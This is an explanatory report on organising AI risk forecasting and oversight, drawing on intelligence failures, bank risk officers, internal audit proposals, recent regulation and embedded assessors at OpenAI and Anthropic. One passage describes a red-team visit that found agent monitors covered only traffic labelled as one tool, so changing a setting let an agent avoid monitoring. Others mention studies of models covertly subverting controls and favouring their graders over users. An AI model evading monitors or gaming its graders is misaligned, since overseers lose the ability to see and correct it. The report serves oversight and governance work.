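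Distance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already arriving in Cuba, Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put them there, largely because it had never taken a risk of that kind. There is little sign that anyone pressed the analysts to reach this conclusion. They relied on the Soviet Union's past behaviour to judge whether it would do something unprecedented, and forecasters of AI have to guard against the same mistake.

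Kent also found that words can convey risk badly. In 1951, his colleagues agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility", but when he asked them what they meant, their estimates ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. In the economic models of advice, people send vague messages because their preferences differ. These analysts had no conflict of interest, but their message was still vague because they hadn't used numbers.

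### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They had written the estimate in about three weeks. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in March 2005. It blamed the mistaken judgements on poor evidence and on analysts who gave too much weight to what they already believed. But it also found that the analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. By the time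 they wrote their estimate, war looked likely, and they knew which answer the White House expected.

These findings are stronger evidence against crude pressure than against capture. Investigators had to rely heavily on analysts' own accounts, and an analyst may not notice that she has started to demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. The Silberman-Robb commission also had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued in 2006 that officials had influenced the work through the questions they kept asking. If an executive asks ten times for evidence that a model is safe and never asks for evidence that it isn't, analysts will spend most of their time looking for evidence of safety, even if all their answers are honest.

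Formal rights to dissent and technical expertise seem to have mattered more in this case than distance from policymakers. The most prominent objection to the nuclear claim came from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small office in a policy department, reporting to the secretary of state. The CIA, which belongs to no policy department, strongly supported the claim. Specialists at the Energy Department also disagreed with the CIA about whether aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Both offices had formal rights to record their dissent in the estimate, and the Energy Department had people who understood enrichment machines. However, both offices wrongly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

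The British inquiry under Lord Butler, which reported in July 2004, found no deliberate distortion by intelligence staff, but it did find that a public dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. It suggested that the chair of the committee responsible for intelligence assessments should be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in his last job. An official who expects no further promotion has less to gain from pleasing ministers. By the same reasoning, a risk analyst who hopes to lead a product team one day has a reason to be agreeable now.

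### How Shell's scenario team reached managers

Pierre Wack's planning team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell is the best-known case of corporate foresight. The team worked in the central planning department in London, apart from the businesses that produced and sold oil, and had access to the managing directors. Because it had no power to approve or block an investment, its record is evidence of whether a separate unit can have influence through information and access alone.

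Wack described the work in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. The team's early scenarios, from 1971, combined uncertainties that managers already knew about, such as high or low growth, and gave them little help in making decisions. The planners concluded that they first had to understand what managers believed. Most managers expected the supply of cheap oil to keep growing. In 1972 the team showed that this would require several unlikely developments at once, which Wack called miracles. Managers who wanted to keep their old forecast then had to argue that all of these developments would happen.

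Shell's team presented its scenarios to the managing directors in September 1972 and then to managers across the company. In October 1973, Arab producers cut oil supplies, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote that Shell responded faster than its competitors, for example by slowing the expansion of its refineries.

The technique seems useful for AI companies because executives can use it without believing a single frightening forecast. Analysts could take a plan to release models every two months and list what must be true for it to be safe: no model gains a dangerous ability between tests, safeguards for each level are ready in advance, and staff notice problems within days. Executives may find this list harder to dismiss than an estimated 10 percent chance of disaster.

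But Shell is one company, and Wack was describing his own success. Nobody knows how Shell would have reacted without him. The case is famous partly because a large shock arrived a year after the presentation. If the oil price had risen in 1983 instead, managers might have stopped listening and closed the team by then, and business schools would have had no reason to teach the case. Companies whose foresight teams gave good warnings that had no effect are less likely to appear in the literature.

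In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed several dozen large firms in 2008 and looked at their results in 2015. They compared the quality of each firm's foresight practices with how much foresight its business environment required. Firms whose practices matched their needs were about 33 percent more profitable than average, and the growth in their market value was about 200 percent higher.

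Measuring foresight seven years before performance makes it less likely that success in 2015 caused the foresight. But firms that were already rich or well managed in 2008 could build better foresight, and they might have done well without it. The sample is small, and the period began with a financial crisis that affected industries very differently. The study also relied on managers' reports of their own practices. A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but companies are unlikely to let researchers assign their planning practices at random.

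Even if foresight did cause the higher profits, this would not show that separate units work better than merged ones, because the preparedness score doesn't compare the two arrangements. It also would not show that foresight prevents harm to outsiders, since a firm could use an accurate forecast to enter a dangerous market before its competitors.

### What transfers to AI companies

The most important difference between these settings is how quickly people discover their mistakes, and who can make them respond.

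| Setting | Evidence of a mistake | Typical delay | Outsiders who can demand change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Defaults and trading losses | Days to years | Bank supervisors |
| Spaceflight | Damage found during and after flights | Weeks | Congress and accident investigators |
| Intelligence | Later events, inspections and archives | Days to decades, or never | Legislatures and official inquiries |
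| Corporate foresight | Prices, sales and competitors' success | Years | Shareholders |
| AI capability forecasts | Test results for the next models | Months | Few, and their powers are new |
| Forecasts of unprecedented AI harm | The harm itself | Unknown | Few, and possibly too late |

Banks have records of millions of loans, so a risk officer can show that a certain kind of borrower defaults twice as often as others. Forecasters of catastrophic harm from AI have no such record. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60 percent if the first analyst is right (0.95¹⁰) and 90 percent if the second is (0.99¹⁰). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the second analyst's estimate by only three to two, and few executives will wait that long to decide whose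 advice to take.

Forecasts of capabilities are easier to check. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that they were accurate and that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. The researchers could score the forecasts because the unit had attached numerical probabilities to them. An AI company could likewise attach probabilities to forecasts of how its next few models will perform on particular tests, then score them. The results would show executives which analysts understand the pace of progress, though an analyst who predicts models' scores on hacking tests well may still misjudge how much damage hackers will do.

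Regulators make a bank's risk officer harder to ignore. They can examine the bank's records and require it to hold more capital, so the officer can warn the chief executive that a risky plan will lead them to act. AI companies now have some legal duties to report dangers and follow their own safety frameworks, but no regulator requires them to hold capital against the harm a future model might do. A risk officer with the same title and reporting line would probably have less influence at an AI company than at a bank, because the regulatory consequences he could warn of would be less serious.

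The bank studies also mostly measure outcomes for shareholders. If a strong risk department helps a bank survive a crisis, the bank's owners benefit directly. An AI company's owners might lose much less than the public from a catastrophic misuse of its model, so they have less reason to fund precautions to prevent it. An AI company therefore can't use the financial benefits that Aebi and colleagues or Rohrbeck and Kum reported to determine how much independence its analysts need to protect other people.

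NASA's experience applies best to late-stage testing and incidents. Shuttle engineers had a machine, a list of requirements and physical evidence of foam loss, much as AI testers have a model, a capability threshold and a set of scores. An authority that controls waivers and decides what counts as an anomaly could stop a product team from explaining away a bad result. Such an authority would be less useful to an analyst who thinks the company needs a new requirement for a model that doesn't exist yet. Her position is closer to Wack's, and she would need access to executives before they settle on a plan.

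The size of the effects found in banks shouldn't transfer at all, because the feedback is so different, but some of the mechanisms might. Creating a post with no power did little at banks after Dodd-Frank, and NASA's safety staff were weak while the programme they checked funded them. Neither finding depends on loss data or on anything specific to lending or spaceflight. They suggest that before an AI company moves its forecasters to another department, it should ask who would pay for their next study and whether anyone would have to respond to it.

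Even a powerful, well-funded team can share its employer's assumptions. Many of the agencies that assessed Iraq's weapons in 2002 had separate budgets and chains of command, and nearly all were wrong about the chemical and biological stockpiles. Risk analysts and product staff at an AI company often come from the same universities, read the same papers and expect roughly the same future. If both groups are wrong about how the next generation of models will behave, they won't discover the error by changing who the analysts report to.

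## Proposed designs inside the company

Most proposals for organising risk work at AI companies assign one group to check another. They are based on practices at banks and other listed companies and contain little about forecasters, so their implications for long-horizon analysis have to be partly inferred.

### Three lines of defence

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts a model that most listed companies already use. The first line is the research and product staff, who build the models and are responsible for finding and reducing the dangers. The second line is a risk department, which gives research and product managers expertise they lack and challenges them when their precautions look weak. The third line is an internal audit team, which checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

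In Schuett's version, a chief risk officer runs the risk department and reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. The head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee. The head of alignment is one of the research managers, although many people would call alignment a safety job.

Schuett places lawyers who only write opinions in the risk department, but says that lawyers with the power to make sure the company complies can belong with the people who run the business. The same test suggests where to place other staff. A forecaster who decides which safeguards to build shares responsibility for the risk, so someone else should check her work. That can be a forecaster who only advises and raises objections.

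Suppose an analyst expects a model due next summer to be able to break into well-protected networks. If she works in research, she can see plans early, an advantage OpenAI's executives have praised. But a boss responsible for both the model and its risks could dismiss her forecast without anyone else seeing it.

A chief risk officer who works in the risk department can take a disagreement to directors, but she has to ask the researchers for unfinished models and test results. Schuett warns that a risk department may not realise it sees only what the business chooses to show it.

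Internal audit would be an odd place for a long-horizon risk analyst. Auditors have to judge whether the company forecasts well, and they couldn't do that fairly if they had made the forecasts.

Schuett named OpenAI's then-new Preparedness team as a rare example of a dedicated risk team at a company of that size. In Schuett's terms, the July 2026 merger moved the people doing that work out of the department that challenges researchers and into the researchers' own department. The Safety Advisory Group can still object to researchers' conclusions, but it doesn't produce forecasts of its own.

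Schuett found no high-quality study of whether his model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey, 75 percent of internal auditors who knew the model said their organisations followed it, but companies may do so out of habit. The better studies cover only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. Managers' impressions are weak evidence that risk fell. Schuett also doubts that findings from other industries would transfer easily to companies built around research.

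Schuett also reports several criticisms from the literature on banks. The people taking risks often earn more by taking bigger ones. Risk departments can be so close to these people that they adopt their attitudes. They can also know too little to challenge them. Schuett thinks that how a company implements the model probably matters more than the model itself. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

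### Internal audit

A chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit assesses how far the board can trust that report. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that part-time directors need this second source because executives may tell them what they want to hear. At the time, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit team. Anthropic may now need one, since many stock exchanges require internal audit, but Schuett observed that audit teams at large technology companies often neglect risks to society.

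Auditors could attend meetings about test results and question convenient interpretations. They could ask why the company skips a test that its competitors run. Schuett also suggested that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to find out how much the tests reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere. They could check whether staff follow the company's safety framework in substance, since anyone who would lose from a pause has a motive to find the safeguards adequate.

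Employees could also take their worries to the auditors, who don't work for management and can inform the board without sending secrets outside the company. An analyst who couldn't persuade her manager could then go to the auditors before she considered resigning.

A useful audit of long-horizon work could be simple. The auditors would collect every forecast from the past two years and record who received it, whether anyone replied, what the company did and what happened. Warnings that nobody answered would be evidence that the forecasters were isolated.

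Errors that consistently favoured the product side would be evidence of capture. If an unbiased team is equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that at least eight of ten independent forecasts err in the product side's favour is about 5.5 percent (56/1,024). Real forecasts aren't independent, because one mistaken belief about the pace of progress can skew all ten the same way, so the auditors would also have to read the reasoning behind them.

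Schuett acknowledges three limits of auditing. Audits cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months more. Senior managers can informally influence even auditors they have no authority over. The results depend on the individual auditors, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

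*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares auditing models with auditing governance. Model audits are expensive, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost less because auditors mostly interview people and read documents. A review of how the company handles forecasts would be a governance audit.

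A cheap audit can also miss a lot. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that documented its risks and wrote policies for handling incidents but failed to fix known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor could similarly confirm that every forecast reached the board on time without noticing that the forecasts were poor.

They also assume that governance changes slowly, so findings about it stay useful longer. At OpenAI, however, an auditor who had mapped the safety staff's reporting lines in January 2026 would have had to redo much of the work in July.

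High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 38 to 51 percent of those 110 days, and gives only limited assurance. Auditors will therefore often be too late to affect a particular launch, but they have more time to affect the response to a forecast about a model two years away.

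A company also has to choose between internal and outside auditors. Its own staff know the systems and can keep secrets more easily, while an outside firm looks more independent but needs access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists when necessary. They warn against letting safety team members audit controls they recently helped design.

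### A chief risk officer and a risk committee

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, proposes separating advice on risk from responsibility for it. Each risk has an owner, a named senior manager who decides what to do about it. A chief risk officer supervises the process and challenges the owners' decisions but is not responsible for any of the risks. Campos and colleagues argue that without a chief risk officer, deadlines and short-term performance are likely to outweigh safety.

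A chief risk officer who doesn't run product launches could speak for forecasters in executive meetings. The officer could also compare dangers across fields and move analysts between them. Critics said nobody at OpenAI clearly had that job after the company's 2026 reorganisation.

But the post can come with no real power, as the experience of banks after Dodd-Frank suggests. Much depends on who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive alone sets the officer's pay and can remove him, the officer could be punished for using his right to speak to directors. A company could require the risk committee's consent for both decisions.

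The officer may also have too much else to do. According to Schuett, risk departments at large technology companies mostly deal with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Work on these threats could crowd out forecasting, just as product launches do, unless forecasting had its own staff whom the officer couldn't easily reassign.

A board risk committee is a permanent group of directors that oversees how the company manages risk. Campos and colleagues consider the board essential because it can overrule senior managers and is responsible for looking further ahead than they do. OpenAI and Anthropic now have committees of roughly this kind, so they have already adopted part of the proposal. The directors still lack a reliable source of information that doesn't depend on the executives.

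Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news. If three managers stand between a forecaster and the board, and each passes on 70 percent of the warnings he receives, the directors will hear 34 percent of them (0.7³). If the forecaster instead reports to a chief risk officer who speaks to the committee directly and also passes on 70 percent, the directors will hear 70 percent.

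### SaferAI's framework

Campos and colleagues combine risk owners, a chief risk officer, board oversight and audit. They also want a culture in which junior staff can report problems without fear, and they want companies to disclose their risks, incidents and governance to outsiders. For forecasters, the most important part of the framework is its timetable.

One proposal would have companies do most of their risk work before the final training run begins, while there is still time to build safeguards and less pressure to launch. Analysts would use scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the resulting model's performance, to estimate which dangerous abilities the model will probably have. The company could then build safeguards against those abilities while training the model.

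Before training, the company would also match each warning sign with a required safeguard. In a fictional example, if a model solves 60 percent of the tasks in a hacking test called Cybench, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If the company can't provide a required safeguard, it must stop development until it can.

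This gives a forecast a default consequence, which Jack Clark's forecast of self-improving AI lacked. It also makes late capture harder, because the company sets the thresholds before anyone knows the model's score.

A product manager who can't argue about the score could still argue about the estimates behind the threshold. Suppose the company tolerates a 1 percent annual chance of a major attack, and analysts estimate a 20 percent chance that a capable group will try one. The safeguards can fail at most 5 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). If the manager persuades the analysts that the chance of an attempt is only 10 percent, the safeguards can fail twice as often and still meet the rule. That estimate would be hard to disprove because there is no history of such attacks.

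Campos and colleagues admit that linking capabilities to numerical risks is hard with current methods. They would prefer that regulators set the level of risk society accepts, as aviation regulators do. Someone inside the company would still estimate whether a model met that level, so those estimates are worth auditing.

### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied (55.4 percent). About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others came from universities or civil society.

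Participants could skip some questions, so the number of answers varies.

| Proposal | Answers | Agreed | Didn't know | Agreed, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 51 | 86.3% | 0% | 86% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 91% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 88% |
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 76% |

Enterprise risk management means managing all of an organisation's risks through one system. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't know the term, and the last column is consistent with this. But support was still lower among those who gave a view.

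Support for these ideas was broad but not unusual for the survey, in which an average of 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording helped. Respondents could support a chief risk officer, for example, without saying how much delay they would accept or whose staff the officer should get. The survey also didn't ask people for their reasons, and its sample included few specialists from older safety-critical industries.

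None of the survey's 50 statements was specifically about long-range forecasting or where forecasters should work. The closest proposed assessing a model's risks before training it, and 94.1 percent of respondents agreed. When participants were asked what was missing, one suggested that companies should systematically forecast the risks and benefits of their technology. The suggestions also included the three lines of defence. The survey therefore doesn't show whether this small group of specialists, questioned in the spring of 2023, would have separated forecasters from product staff.

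### What law and codes require

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework, and explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

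The law doesn't require a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or a separate risk department. A company can merge all its analysts into product teams and still comply if it describes that arrangement accurately.

SB 53 can make a voluntary promise more binding. If a company writes in its framework that its forecasters report directly to the board, it must keep that arrangement until it changes the framework, and it must publish its reasons for any material change. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a major model. The duty to follow the framework also gives company lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible in it.

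In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted the chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show that it complies by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

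The code divides responsibility for systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four parts.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from the company's models | Executives who run research and products |
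| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit |

This is close to the three lines of defence with the board above them. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, had worked with Schuett on the 2023 survey, so the resemblance isn't independent support for Schuett's proposals. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets companies decide how to organise and staff the assurance work.

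The proposal is stricter about monitoring. A company is presumed to have divided these responsibilities properly if it meets several conditions, including that the executive responsible for support and monitoring does not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. This condition applies to the executive, so a company could still put individual forecasters in product teams if someone outside those teams monitored the work.

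At OpenAI, Mark Chen is responsible for both research and the safety teams, so he couldn't hold the monitoring role under this presumption. OpenAI could give the role to another executive and leave the analysts where they are, or try to show that it complies in some other way. Either would be compatible with the July 2026 merger, though the first would require an executive who could challenge Chen.

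Two other parts of the code could help forecasters more directly. Companies must give people with risk responsibilities suitable resources, including computing power and access to information. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions. Each company therefore has to write down at least one long-range forecast, whichever team produces it, and directors can ask what the company has done about it.

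### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are judgements about how each design would treat long-range forecasts. Nobody has tested the designs against one another in an AI company.

| Design | Protection from capture | Protection from isolation | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in research or product teams | Weak | Strong, if managers listen | Fast | Low |
| Risk department under a chief risk officer | Moderate, if the board controls the officer's pay and dismissal | Depends on the officer's influence | Moderate | A second group of experts |
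| Internal audit | Can detect it afterwards | Can find warnings that nobody answered | Six weeks to a year | Scarce specialists and time from the staff they audit |
| Board risk committee | Strong against pressure from executives | Strong only for warnings that reach it | Slow between meetings | Low |
| SaferAI's framework | Strong late in development, weaker when setting estimates | Strong, because thresholds require action | Slow before training, faster before launch | High |

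Speed matters less for long-horizon risk analysis than for testing. Six weeks is a long wait for a team with a finished model, but not for people discussing one due in 18 months. A company could therefore put its forecasters under a chief risk officer without sending every launch through the same department.

The designs also compensate for one another's weaknesses. The risk department can argue against a plan before the company commits to it, and auditors can later check whether anyone responded to its objections. SaferAI's thresholds determine what the company must do when a forecast proves right, which neither a chief risk officer nor an audit team does alone. But all the designs can fail if everyone involved believes that progress will be slow.

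### Paperwork and diffused responsibility

Critics of the three lines model argue that extra layers waste time and lead people to rely on each other to catch problems. Schuett quotes a similar complaint from the literature: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The bank study suggests one way this could happen, since it concluded that chief risk officers made other managers less careful.

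Extra reviewers protect the company less if each relies on the others to catch errors. If three independent reviewers each miss 40 percent of serious errors, about 6 percent will get past all three (0.4³). If relying on one another makes them careless enough to miss 70 percent each, about 34 percent will get past all three (0.7³), only slightly fewer than the 40 percent that one careful reviewer would miss.

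Schuett replies that the model is meant to make responsibility clearer. Managers in research and product teams own the risks, and he advises against splitting final responsibility between executives. For catastrophic dangers, he would accept some duplicated work to avoid leaving a gap. In the internal audit paper, he warns that uncoordinated reports from different reviewers can tire directors out, and he recommends that reviewers use the same terms and combine their reports where possible.

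This addresses the complaint about responsibility better than the complaint about time. If a risk department, auditors and directors each spend two weeks on a forecast, one after another, the research manager waits six weeks for a decision. They could share their evidence and work at the same time, but each group would have to trust material it hadn't collected itself. A company could reduce the problem by naming one manager who must answer each major forecast by a fixed date. The risk department could challenge her answer straight away, and the auditors could check later whether she had done what she promised.

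## Assessors from outside the company

An assessor who works for another organisation doesn't depend on an AI company for her salary or promotion, but she can study only what the company lets her see. An embedded assessor works inside the company and gets better evidence because she has access to some of its systems and staff, although the company still decides how much she gets.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors, whether or not its rivals did the same. He argued that outsiders need such access to verify that AI companies follow the safety practices they announce. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of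 Microsoft expressed general support.

### Two earlier visits

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as protection against blind spots. But a remote test of a model can't reveal blind spots in how the company monitors its own use of that model.

In March 2026, METR sent one researcher to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label, so an agent could avoid monitoring altogether. METR said some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

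METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, made the second visit, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and they couldn't query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues reported that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even generous access is of limited use if assessors don't have time to read what they receive.

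### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose three organisations that test AI models and one, Goodfire, that studies what happens inside them.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
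| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

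Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

Apollo can talk only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

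OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's publications, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Under the terms that Zvi quoted, Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her colleagues ignored an alarm, but the logs don't show this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers might be suspicious because they would know something was missing, but they couldn't tell whether it was a serious failure or a trade secret.

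Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce will see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. It can request more access, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

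The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a serious limit for anyone interested in future AI, because these models may be the best available evidence about what the public will be using next year. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests fail on one of them, the SSC will know, but governments and other companies won't learn it from Transluce's report.

### The dispute over employee-like access

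Critics soon pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

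OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the approved list, and that it had a process for confirming what assessors learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

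The critics are right about the level of access. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is harder to judge whether the pilots are a first step towards the original pledge or a replacement for it. OpenAI and Transluce intend the 2027 follow-up to include information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI provides this information, the assessors will be much closer to examining the questions that matter for isolation.

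A list of approved staff can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to. Suppose ten of 200 safety staff know about a flaw, and the company approves 20 of the 200 for interviews. Even if it chose them at random, there would be about a 34 percent chance that none of the ten was on the list. The assessors could ask to interview someone else, but they would have to know whom to ask for, and reading internal messages would help them find out.

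Zvi made a different objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checks were Amodei's main reason for wanting embedded assessors. Better access to Slack wouldn't fix this unless OpenAI also widened the assessors' assignments. METR, for example, had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something less extensive.

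### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, a month before OpenAI did. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

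METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
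|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A defined task for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Conversations with staff | Open, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff, with others on request, in Apollo's case |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential or other non-public information |

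METR's terms at Anthropic are therefore much closer to Altman's pledge than OpenAI's terms are, but METR is the only assessor to receive them. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Assessors in the middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval.

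Anthropic didn't offer these terms easily. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Another person said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

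The ban on architectural details may be an example. Forecasters often assume that the next model will resemble the last one, and a new architecture is one reason it might not. METR could thoroughly assess Anthropic's current safeguards and still not know about a planned change that would make them obsolete.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. He warned that METR's six assessors would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in May, or about 500 for each assessor. Banks also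 can't ask their examiners to leave, because the examiners work for a regulator.

### How much of this is forecasting

OpenAI's programme deals almost entirely with existing models and safeguards. Apollo's four claims are about what models did in training, in tests and in use. Transluce is judging current tests, and METR is studying one training run. None of these tasks requires an assessor to estimate what a model due in 2028 will be able to do, or to judge whether OpenAI is preparing for it.

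Some of the results could still help forecasters. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which Apollo studied models at different points in training and found that they can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. If OpenAI plans longer training runs, that trend is also a warning about future models.

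METR has done more forward-looking work at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for METR's 2025 review of an early risk report. In 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used its models. METR saw some of this evidence and judged whether it was adequate. METR's November study of the pace of Anthropic's development is even closer to long-horizon risk analysis.

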